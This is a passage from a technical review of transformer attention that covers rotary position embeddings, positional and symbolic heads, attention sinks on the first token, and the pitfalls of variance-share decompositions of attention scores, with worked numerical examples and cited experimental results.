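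Jonasson then left this pair out of the sum. Up to a distance of about 50 tokens, this raised the curve by a nearly constant amount, which barely changes the softmax output. The omission mattered at longer distances, where the cosines of the faster pairs periodically realign and would draw attention to distant tokens if the slow pair did not lower their scores. The largest positional contribution in this head therefore has almost no effect on the choice between two nearby tokens, so sorting the terms by size would be misleading for a prompt as short as the jam prompt.

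Averages also miss unusual tokens. In the same head, the keys of the end-of-text marker and the first line break point in a very different direction from the average key, and these tokens attract a large share of the attention. Jonasson notes that the sum of cosines cannot capture these attention sinks.

### Rotary scores that are nearly sums

Rotary scores can mix distance and content in complicated ways, but in trained models they may not. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, tested this on a Llama 3.2 model. They first approximated each head's scores as a sum of one number per distance, one per query and one per key. These sums had a correlation of 0.865 with the true scores. That figure somewhat overstates how well a simple sum describes attention, because the number for each query cancels in the softmax and may account for part of the fit.

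Their second test avoids the problem. They held one query fixed and computed its score with every key at every distance, including distances where the key does not occur. They then fitted these scores with one number per distance and one per key. The correlation rose to 0.947. An explicit formula they derived from the structure of the queries and keys reached 0.959.

In Han and Ji's explanation, the model has a few slow rotary pairs with large average keys and small deviations from them. The average key is so large that even a slight rotation changes its contribution to the score, which gives the distance part. The deviation is small and barely rotates, so its contribution stays almost the same at any distance, which gives the content part. The rest of the score is small by comparison. They report that randomly initialised models do not have this pattern, so training must have produced it.

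Moderate changes to position also do little harm to the model. Swapping 5% of the tokens with nearby ones lowered its accuracy at answering questions about scientific papers from 42.5% to 42.3%. Shuffling half of the tokens lowered it to 37.4%. Shifting the position indices inside the attention layers, without changing the text, had similar effects.

This is the best evidence that "position" and "content" remain useful labels in rotary models. However, a correlation of 0.947 leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained, which could still change the result of a close comparison like the one between "Z" and "O". Han and Ji also write the distance part as a function of both the query and the distance, so each query may have its own kernel even if the sum fits perfectly.

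### Which heads use position

Averages over all heads hide large differences between them. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much position could affect each head without running the model on any text. The starting point is another way to split the rotary score:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top\big(R^{-\Delta}-I\big)W_K x_j.$$

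The first term is the score at distance zero, and the second is the change that the rotation makes. The measure, $\rho$, compares the sizes of the two matrices, averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the context:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top(R^{-\Delta}-I)W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}.$$

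Bento compared $\rho$ with an induction score, which measures how strongly a head behaves like an induction head on repeated random sequences. Heads with higher induction scores had lower $\rho$ in all four models.

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of heads by $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
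| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

This makes sense, because an induction head has to find an earlier occurrence wherever it is. But Bento stresses that $\rho$ measures how much a head's score can depend on distance, not how much it does in practice. If $\rho$ is zero, the score does not change across the sampled distances on any input. A head with a high $\rho$ may still ignore distance on a particular text, because $\rho$ covers every direction the residual stream could take and real vectors may occupy only a few of them. A high $\rho$ also does not show that a head has a positional kernel, since a head that matches content in fast rotary pairs would have a high $\rho$ too, because the rotation would change its matches.

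Bento also tested YaRN, a method that stretches a model's rotary angles to cover longer texts. On short inputs, the original Mistral-7B has a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 7.6. This rose to 19.4 with YaRN on all heads, but only to 12.9 with YaRN on the half with the highest $\rho$. Without a comparison with a randomly chosen half, it is unclear whether choosing heads by $\rho$ helped or whether changing fewer heads did less damage.

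Pythia-1B allows a more direct test of use because it rotates only 64 of the 256 coordinates in each head's queries and keys, so the score is exactly the sum of a rotated and an unrotated part. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use this to examine a late head that helps the model close nested brackets. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head contributes to this choice, since accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points when the researchers removed the part of its output that points towards closing brackets.

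They recomputed the head's attention from each part of the score and counted how often the largest weight fell on the matching opening bracket:

| Coordinates used | Largest weight on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| All | 17.57% |
| Unrotated only | 15.27% |
| Rotated only | 0.041% |

The unrotated coordinates keep most of the correct localisation, and the rotated ones alone keep almost none. Adding the rotated coordinates to the unrotated ones improves localisation by 2.3 percentage points, perhaps because a preference for certain distances can break ties between similar brackets.

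In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues held the distance fixed and replaced the matching bracket's key with one from another string that had a different type of opening bracket in the same position. Average attention to that position fell from 18.3% to 6.3%, so the head is sensitive to what the key contains.

Both results concern one head on an artificial task, and even the intact head gives its largest weight to the correct bracket in fewer than one case in five. Unrotated coordinates can also carry position if earlier layers have written it into the residual stream, and Ji and colleagues identify a 32-dimensional part of that stream that varies with position. So the test shows that this head hardly relies on rotation to find the bracket, but the head may still use position.

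### Swapping the keys

One can test any head, whatever its position scheme, by rearranging the keys and checking whether the scores move with them. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on a given input if each position keeps its score no matter which key occupies it, and symbolic if each key keeps its score wherever it is placed.

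A head can be both only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. To see why, take keys A and B at positions 1 and 2. If the head is positional, B would get the same score at position 1 as A does. If it is also symbolic, B gets the same score at position 1 as at position 2. The scores of A and B must then be equal. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that only come close to these definitions:

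$$\operatorname{Var}(s) \le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2}.$$

The left side is the variance of one query's scores over the earlier keys. On the right, $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the change in a position's score when another key moves there, $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ is the change in a key's score when it moves elsewhere, and the bars denote averages over all rearrangements. A head whose scores vary widely therefore cannot be close to both the purely positional and the purely symbolic ideal. A head whose score is a positional kernel plus a content term is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic.

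The researchers applied the test to Google's gemma-2-2b-it with a binding task much like the jam prompt. The text lists 256 people and their favourite colours, then asks for one person's favourite colour. They divided the input into blocks, swapped pairs of blocks, and checked whether the average attention stayed in place or moved with the content. Early-layer heads tended to be more positional, and late-layer heads more symbolic.

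The balance also depended on which person the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated when it was the first person in the list, and the balance gradually reversed as the person's position moved towards the end. A head's score on this test therefore depends on the prompt as well as the head. In the jam prompt, asking about the hat instead of the jam might change the score.

Within heads, slow rotary pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means they spread attention almost evenly. One head in the middle of the model scored fairly high on both measures because most of its score came from slow pairs and some came from moderately fast pairs.

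To test whether rotation speed causes the difference, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models with a single head and a single rotation speed. Models with a fairly fast rotation learned to return the symbol at a given position, and models with a slow one learned to find the number attached to a given symbol. Neither kind did well at the other's task. In a third task, the model had to find the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. The researchers proved that, in a simple model of this type, no purely positional or purely symbolic head can solve this task, but a head with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair can.

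The test has an important limitation for binding, because a key vector in a later layer contains information about more than its own token, and all of it moves when the researchers move the key. If an earlier head has recorded which token came before, the test counts that information as symbolic, even though it is about position.

### The previous token

A head can directly favor the preceding token because of the rotation and the average vectors. In Phi-1, Jonasson found that the heads with the largest average vectors in the fastest rotary pair have an angle of about one radian between the average query and the average key. Since this pair turns by one radian per token, its cosine is largest at a distance of one token.

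One pair cannot single out the previous token, however. Its contribution is proportional to $\cos(\Delta-1)$, which is 1 at a distance of one token, 0.54 at two, and back up to 0.96 at seven. Other pairs have to help distinguish the previous token from those at other distances. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that attend at a fixed distance and whose scores depend almost entirely on that distance. Removing the fastest of the model's 64 rotation speeds weakened this behaviour most, and removing the slowest weakened it least.

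Attention to the preceding token also produces features that record what that token was. In the "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues found many links from "Aunt" features at the first "Aunt" to "last token was 'Aunt'" features at "Sally", and nearly all the strong links ran through the same few heads. A later head can match the new feature from any distance, and a decomposition of that head's score lists the match as an ordinary feature pair.

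The feature "token after 'Mary'" is content for the head that reads it, although an earlier head had to write it by attending to the previous token. It records the identity of the preceding token, so "Sue" has the feature in "Mary Sue" but would lose it if the two names were swapped.

This also puts Bento's result in context. Induction heads depend on features of this kind, and they can have a low positional capacity because an earlier head has already used position to produce those features. A low $\rho$ means that the last step does not require the distance, even though the process as a whole depends on which token follows which.

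The reason the earlier heads attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" is less clear. Kamath and colleagues found feature pairs linking "first name" with "title preceding name", which suggests that the heads attend to a title because the current token is a name. But a head that always attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern.

In ordinary text, titles almost always come right before names, so most examples cannot separate the two explanations. The steering experiments on this text do not separate them either, because they changed the later heads that attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". If Haiku uses rotary embeddings, each feature pair's contribution to the score also depends on the distance between the tokens. A match between "first name" and "title preceding name" could be strong at a distance of one token and weak at five, but the list would show only its value at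 the distance in the prompt.

In "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob", "Bob" is a first name, and "Aunt" and "Uncle" are both titles that precede names. If the feature pair contributes equally to the scores for both titles, it cannot explain why "Bob" should attend to "Uncle" rather than "Aunt". A positional term that favours "Uncle" by 3 points would give it about 95% of the attention that the two titles share. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter in such a text, because the name should attend to the most recent title.

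A text without a title, such as "I always loved visiting Sally", would also help distinguish a pure previous-token head from one that attends to titles. A previous-token head would attend from "Sally" to "visiting", while a title head should not. The actual head may well depend on both content and position, like the Gemma 7B head that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the preceding token.

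In the jam prompt, both labels carry the same "last token was 'box'" feature. Rotation can make a later match between this feature and the final "Box" favour one label, whereas without rotation the match would raise both scores equally. Suppose the match adds 3 points at distance zero, in a pair that rotates by 0.1 radians per token. "Z", 18 tokens away, gets $3\cos 1.8$, or about −0.7, and "O", 11 tokens away, gets $3\cos 1.1$, or about 1.4. If nothing else distinguished the labels, "O" would receive about 88% of the attention that the two share, and the model would probably choose the wrong box for the jam.

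## How does the attention sink on the first token enter the score?

In many heads, the first token takes most of the attention, and the two labels in the jam prompt can only divide what the other tokens leave. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on BOS, the first token, in a typical prompt. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant to it. Attending to the first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vector is small.

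### The sink as a threshold

Let the sink be at position 0, and combine the scores of all the other keys into one number:

$$L_i = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}.$$

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this number to rewrite the head's output. If the sink's value vector is zero, the output is

$$o_i \approx \sigma(L_i - s_{i0}) \sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde\alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

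where $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention each token would get if the sink were absent. The sink leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged and scales down the whole output. Its score is a threshold: half of the output gets through when $L_i$ equals $s_{i0}$.

In the earlier example, BOS scored 6, "Z" 3 and "O" 2, so $L_i$ is about 3.3 and 6% of the output gets through. If a match between the question and the jam adds 5 points to "Z", $L_i$ rises to 8.0 and 88% gets through, nearly all of it from "Z".

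A sink adds its constant only to the first column of scores, so unlike the key bias, it doesn't cancel in the softmax. If it adds 6 points there in every row, then for every query, the other keys must make up the same 6 points to score higher than the first token.

Many keys that each score well below the sink can together receive more attention than it does. Against a sink that scores 6, twenty tokens that each score 0 get about 5% of the attention in total, while a thousand get 71%. The weight on BOS can therefore change with the length of the text even if its score stays the same.

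OpenAI's GPT-OSS models contain the simplest version of such a threshold. As *Heads of Security* (2026) describes, each head has one learned number that is included with the other scores in the softmax. The model then discards the weight on this number without rescaling the rest. The threshold is the same for every query by design, and it needs no token.

### Why the first key scores high

Most models have to build their sink from an ordinary key. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined the first token's key in Llama 3 8B. After the first few layers, this token's residual-stream vector is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. A short key would normally give a low score, but this one lies at a small angle to most queries, which more than makes up for its length.

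Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token works as a "key bias". This is not the learned bias $b_K$ but something more like an extra key with a column of its own. To test the idea, they trained small models with such a key in every head and counted the heads that gave it, or the first token, more than 30% of their attention on average. I.e. the table shows the sink rate for each:

| Addition to each head | Sink rate, added key | Sink rate, first token |
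|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.00% |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% |

The sink moved to the added key, even when that key carried no information. When the researchers gave the key a large fixed value vector instead of a zero vector, the sink returned to the first token. A sink therefore needs a value vector that disrupts the output little.

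Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with an unnormalised sigmoid of each score, so that a head could give every token a low weight. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Small models with a normalised sigmoid still developed sinks, which suggests that sinks form because the weights must sum to one.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, locate the sink in a particular term of the expanded score. The product of the query bias and the key is much larger at the first position than anywhere else, in most heads of the deeper layers. This term is the same for every query. They changed parts of GPT-2 small and measured the average attention on the first token in layers 4 to 11:

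| Change | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |

The sink in GPT-2 depends on the first position vector and hardly at all on which token is there. The first feed-forward layer turns this vector into one with a few extremely large coordinates, and the query biases align with the resulting key.

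Removing the query biases leaves 45% of the original attention, but this figure does not measure the other terms' share of the score. In a single head, lowering the BOS score by about 1.3 points would be enough to reduce attention to BOS from 56% to 25%. The intervention also changes every layer, so later queries and keys differ from the originals.

Many models have no query bias and develop sinks anyway. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the sink in Llama models to the rule that tokens may not attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, while every other token averages several value vectors. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If the value vectors have length one and any two have an expected dot product of $c$, a head's output at position $i$ has the expected squared length

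$$c + (1-c)\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2.$$

The sum is 1 for the first token and smaller for any token that spreads its attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward layers amplify this difference, and within two layers the first token has a very long vector whose direction is nearly the same in every text.

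This circuit explains a result from Gu and colleagues. Llama 3 8B has a sink in 99% of its heads on ordinary text and in 91% on random tokens, but in none when the text is one token repeated. Averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, so every copy looks like a first token. GPT-2 XL, which adds a different position vector to each copy, still has a sink in 62% of its heads on repeated tokens.

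The largest coordinates at BOS are about a hundred times the size of those at later tokens in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2. A single feed-forward layer produces most of this difference in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2, while in Gemma 2 it builds up gradually. The coordinates also affect attention directly. In GPT-2 small, slightly increasing the largest one after normalisation raises the attention on BOS for 99.9% of heads and positions from layer 4 to layer 11.

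Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why such extreme values are useful. Normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates, so the vector that the heads read is almost constant and can serve as an extra set of parameters. But a sink does not require extreme values, because the sinks remained when Sun and colleagues suppressed these values by arranging the normalisation layers differently.

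### Removing BOS

If position alone makes the sink, a model without BOS should use whatever token comes first. Peng and colleagues removed BOS from several models and measured the sink rate:

| Model | Layers counted | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All but the first two | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All but the first two | 91.5% | 90.9% |
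| Mistral 7B | All | 87.5% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, removing BOS matters only until the circuit has rebuilt the sink on the new first token. In Mistral, the sink depends on BOS itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which stops later tokens in long texts from attending to the first one, so the model could not rely on position zero during training.

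The training data may offer another explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on data where BOS always came first, and removing it reduced the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05%. Models trained without a fixed BOS still formed a sink on the first token in 65% of heads. When BOS always comes first in training, the data don't distinguish the token from its position, so the model may learn to rely on either. However, Barbero's models became very poor at predicting text without BOS, while Mistral's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.

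A special token later in the text can also become the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that when one token in a text was replaced with an end-of-sequence marker, the marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of cases with ordinary attention. A sink term can therefore depend on the key's position, its identity or both, so "positional" is not always the right label.

### Why models learn sinks

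Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. They derive an upper limit on how much a change in one token's input can affect another token's final vector. The limit is the sum, over all routes between the two tokens through the layers, of the product of the attention weights along each route. Attention on BOS reduces the weights on the other routes, which slows the spread of the change.

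To check this, they changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when they removed BOS. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing BOS can also damage a model trained with it, as their training runs show.

Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on BOS rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more. However, Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks clearly increased with model size in only one, Pythia.

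A simpler explanation is that the sink lets a head output nothing. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a sink is necessary for a task in which a head must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the head gives ordinary tokens some weight when it should output zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, but then it cannot output their average at the trigger. Only BOS, which is not part of the average, can safely take the weight. A head that uses an unnormalised ReLU instead of the softmax can solve the same task without a sink.

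Ran-Milo's single-layer models put almost all their attention on BOS until the trigger appears. Over-mixing cannot explain these sinks, because a single layer mixes tokens only once. In a deep model, the over-mixing explanation is compatible with the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing. But the proof covers a task that requires an output of almost exactly zero, and real heads may work with a small nonzero output.

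Models can also do without sinks if they have another way to switch heads off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews an experiment that multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current token. Attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all heads shared one gate, it fell only to 30.1%, presumably because heads need to switch off at different times.

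Peng and colleagues compared such a gate with a method that forces a strong sink to form. In one setting, the gated model had a sink rate of 0.5% and the forced one 71.3%. Both averaged about 54.6 on a set of language tasks, while the ordinary model averaged 52.3, so the sink itself does not seem to be what improves the scores. Sun and colleagues also found that they could suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. They see the sink as a way for individual heads to favour nearby context, and link its strength mainly to the dimension of the heads and the lengths of the training texts.

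### Does the threshold depend on the query?

BOS attends only to itself, so without rotation its key $k_0$ in a given head is the same in every text. The query can still change its score. Leaving out the error, and treating normalisation as fixed, we have

$$s_{i0} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big[\beta_Q^\top k_0 + \sum_f a_{f,i}\,(W_Q v_f)^\top k_0\Big].$$

The first term is the threshold that all queries share. The sum depends on which features are active at the query and can raise or lower the threshold. Under rotary embeddings, even the first term changes with the query's distance from the first token, unless it comes mostly from slowly rotating pairs of dimensions.

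*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports that the query's position vector accounts for nearly all of the variation in attention on BOS in three early heads of GPT-2 small, with $R^2$ values of 0.996, 0.935 and 0.911. Later queries attend less to BOS in the two layer 1 heads and more in the layer 2 head.

These figures describe attention weights, which can vary while the score stays fixed. Later queries have more keys, so the weight on BOS can fall, as it does in the two layer-1 heads, even with a constant threshold. The weight rises in the layer-2 head, so either the score of BOS goes up with the query's position or the scores of the other keys go down.

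The study attributes the effect to the position vector in the query. In the expansion, the effect falls among the products of query features and key features, where a positional feature at the query is paired with whatever distinguishes BOS at the key. It cannot come from the query bias, which is the same at every position, or from the product of the query's position with the key bias, which is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. A list of feature pairs would therefore include this sink effect among the apparent content terms.

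These heads have a nonzero value vector at BOS, so the amount of attention on BOS also gives later layers information about how far along the text the query is. This amount alone explains between 23% and 41% of the variation in each head's output for a given token. When the researchers removed the positional part of the output from a group of five heads that includes these three, the model's loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0011 when they removed a random part of the same size. The increase was largest, at 0.028, for tokens inside numbers.

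Content may also turn a sink on or off. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which otherwise attends to BOS, has its largest value vector at the apostrophe and its smallest at BOS. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but mostly to the first token in encyclopaedia articles. Neither pattern shows that the query changes the threshold. The apostrophe's key could score above a constant threshold, and code may contain more keys that match.

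*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, shows that a gate computed from the current token is equivalent to a sink whose strength depends on that token. Such gates worked better than fixed sink tokens. This suggests that an adjustable threshold is useful, but not that heads in ordinary models have one.

### Telling a fixed sink from a switched one

A useful measurement has to ignore anything that raises all the scores in a row equally. One way is to compare the key of BOS with the average key $\bar k$ of the other tokens:

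$$T_i = \frac{q_i^\top (k_0 - \bar k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

If $T_i$ hardly changes from one query to the next, the sink works like a bias. If it does change, expanding $q_i$ into features can show which ones cause the change. To separate the effect of position from that of the growing number of keys, one could place the same token at different positions and mask some earlier tokens so that each query has the same number of keys.

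A stronger test would be to intervene on the head, holding $T_i$ at its average for every query and leaving the differences between the other keys unchanged. If the sink acts like a bias, the head would still switch on and off as before, because matching keys would still rise above the threshold. It would stop switching, or switch at the wrong times, if query features control the sink.

Suppose that in the jam prompt a feature at the final "Box", something like "an answer comes next", lowers the score of BOS from 6 to 1 and changes no other score. Attention on "Z" rises from under 5% to 67%, and attention on "O" from under 2% to 24%. The feature pair responsible appears only in the list for BOS, not in the list for "Z", because the score of "Z" hasn't changed.

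## What share of the score's variance does each term carry, and what does that share mean?

To claim that position or the sink dominates a head's scores, one needs a way to compare the terms, and a common one is the variance share. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If the score of key $j$ is a sum of terms, $s_j = \sum_m t_{m,j}$, its variance over the keys is

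$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \sum_m \operatorname{Var}(t_m) + 2\sum_{m<m'} \operatorname{Cov}(t_m, t_{m'}),$$

and the share of term $m$ is $\operatorname{Var}(t_m)/\operatorname{Var}(s)$. A term that is the same for every key has no variance and gets a share of zero, so the share avoids one fault of a list sorted by size. But it depends on several choices, and in a head with an attention sink these can change the content share from a tenth to the whole.

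### An example with ten keys

Suppose a query can attend to ten keys. The sink term adds 6 points to the first key, the content term adds 2 points to the right entity, and everything else is zero. The sink term has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of $36/10 - 0.6^2 = 3.24$. The content term has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of $4/10 - 0.2^2 = 0.36$. Because the two terms raise different keys, their covariance is negative, at $-0.12$. The variance of the total score includes twice the covariance, so it is $3.24 + 0.36 - 0.24 = 3.36$.

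The content term therefore accounts for about 11% of the variance. If BOS is excluded, it accounts for all of the variance, because nothing else distinguishes the other nine keys. The softmax gives BOS 96% of the attention and the correct entity less than 2%. The correct entity gets 48% of the attention that goes to the other nine keys, but would get only 11% of it without the content term. If the value vector at BOS is close to zero, the way attention is divided among those nine keys largely determines what information the head moves.

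The content term's share of the variance also poorly predicts how much attention the entity gets. With a thousand keys instead of ten, content still accounts for about 10% of the variance, but the right entity gets only 0.7% of the attention outside BOS because that attention is also spread over 998 other keys. In the ten-key example, if the sink adds 12 points instead of 6, the content share falls to 3%, but the entity still gets 48% of the attention outside BOS.

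### Choices behind the number

The same ten scores give quite different shares under different definitions:

| How one computes the share | Sink | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Each term's own variance | 96% | 11% |
| Covariance divided equally | 93% | 7% |
| Regression, sink first | 89% | 11% |
| Regression, content first | 95% | 5% |
| Own variance, BOS left out | 0% | 100% |
| Own variance, pooled with a row that scores 10 points higher | 11% | 1% |

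The first row sums to 107% because it leaves out the negative covariance, which belongs to neither term alone. In a regression, the term that comes first gets all the variance it can explain, and the other gets the rest. Lee and colleagues point out a similar problem in their own method, which divides a score by projecting the query onto one feature subspace after another. If the subspaces overlap, the order of the projections determines which feature gets credit for the overlap.

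The covariance is small here, but it can be large. Suppose the right entity is also the nearest one, and position and content each add 2 points to its score. Each term's own variance is then a quarter of the total, and the remaining half is covariance. No calculation on this row alone can show how much of that half is due to position.

The last row of the table concerns which scores one compares. Suppose a second query scores each of the ten keys 10 points higher than the first query did. Both queries have the same attention pattern, but pooling their scores raises the variance from 3.36 to 28.36, and the extra 25 comes entirely from a difference that the softmax removes. Centring, which subtracts each query's mean score before pooling, solves this. Bento notes that the positional capacity $\rho$ is also sensitive to such row constants, although weight decay, a training penalty on large weights,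 should discourage components that do not affect the output.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) measures shares within one row of attention scores in a one-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. The row belongs to the token that collects information about the whole image. The study drops the terms that are constant across keys and compares the rest by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The product of the two tokens' vectors, without the query bias, has 76%, 77%, 91% and 76% of the total standard deviation in the four heads.

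Standard deviations do not add the way uncorrelated variances do, so a 76% share of the standard deviation would be only 58% of the variance if the remaining terms were uncorrelated. The figures also do not separate content from position, because both are in the vectors being multiplied. The study found a left-to-right gradient in the query-bias term as well, so even that term can make attention depend on position.

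A term's share of the variance in the scores can also differ from its share in the attention weights. If all scores are zero, a query with $n$ available keys gives each key a weight of $1/n$. Since $n$ depends on the query's position, position then explains all the variation in the weights, even though the scores don't vary.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tries to separate this effect from position information in the residual stream. It measures how much better a regression predicts attention when the predictors include the absolute positions of both tokens, and then repeats the measurement without the causal mask, the rule that tokens may not attend to later ones. Without the mask, every query has the same number of keys. If $\Delta R^2$ is the improvement in explained variance, the share due to the mask is

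$$1 - \frac{\Delta R^2_{\text{bidirectional}}}{\Delta R^2_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The formula assumes that the effects of the mask and the residual stream add up, so it again omits any interaction between them.

### Variance that does not affect the attention pattern

A sink can make an important content term look small. A decomposition can also explain nearly all the variance of the scores and still give the wrong attention pattern.

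Suppose key A scores 2, key B scores 0, four other keys score −20 and another four score −40. A gets 88% of the attention, B gets 12%, and the other eight get practically nothing. Here are two imperfect reconstructions of these scores:

| | A | B | Four keys | Four keys | Variance explained | Attention on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 2 | 0 | −20 | −40 | – | 88% |
| Reconstruction 1 | 1 | 1 | −20 | −40 | 99.9% | 50% |
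| Reconstruction 2 | 2 | 0 | −30 | −30 | 66% | 88% |

The first reconstruction reproduces the low scores exactly but misses the only difference that materially affects the attention pattern. The second misses a third of the score's variance, yet its attention pattern is correct to many decimal places.

Pattern-irrelevant variance is variance that can be removed without changing the attention pattern. It includes differences among very low scores, as in this example, and constants added to whole rows. It can also occur in the queries and keys. If the keys vary in a direction in which no query has a component, the variance of the keys increases but no score changes. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning* suggests that heads inherit much of this variance from the residual stream. Part of the evidence is that ordinary dictionaries for the head's vectors had to be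 very large to reproduce the pattern well.

Kamoda and colleagues found a clear case of irrelevant variation in the first layer of GPT-2. The product of the query's and key's position vectors varies in waves along the text. Another positional term, from the query bias and the key's position vector, increases steadily towards the current token. When the researchers added the two terms and applied the softmax, nearly all the attention fell on nearby tokens, and the waves almost disappeared. Over most of the text, the waves contribute to the variance of the scores but hardly affect where the head attends.

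### Song and Zhong's analysis of variance

So far the terms were given in advance. In a trained model, we first have to decide which part of a vector represents position. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) did this for language models by adapting two-way analysis of variance, a classical statistical method.

The method is easiest to understand from an experiment on crops. If every fertiliser is tried on every soil, one can average over soils to get the effect of each fertiliser, and over fertilisers to get the effect of each soil. Song and Zhong do the same with residual-stream vectors, with positions and texts in place of fertilisers and soils. The vector at position $t$ of text $c$ becomes

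$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + r_{c,t}.$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average of all vectors. The positional effect $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context effect $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual $r_{c,t}$ is what remains of each vector after subtracting these three terms.

"Context" here means the whole text. In the jam prompt, the context effect might represent that the text is about boxes. The effect is the same at "Z" and "O", so it cannot distinguish them. Any information that the jam goes with "Z" would have to be in the residual.

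Every key in a row comes from the same text, so without rotation and with the normalisation held fixed, the score terms that use the key's $\mu$ or $\text{ctx}_c$ are constant across the row and cancel in the softmax. Only the key's positional effect and residual can then change the attention pattern, although any of the query's four parts may contribute.

Song and Zhong group the query-key products into four kinds: position with position, position with context, context with position, and context with context. In the language models they studied, the position-with-position part often dominated. This is evidence that position can matter a great deal, but they do not report what fraction of the score variance each part explains, either within rows or over all token pairs.

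They also leave the first token out of all their measurements, so the sink cannot be the reason for this result. Including that token could have distorted the analysis badly. If the first of 512 vectors is a hundred times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 95% of their total squared length. The normalisation layer evens out these lengths before the head computes its keys, but the sink still gets a high score.

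### Content and position in vision transformers

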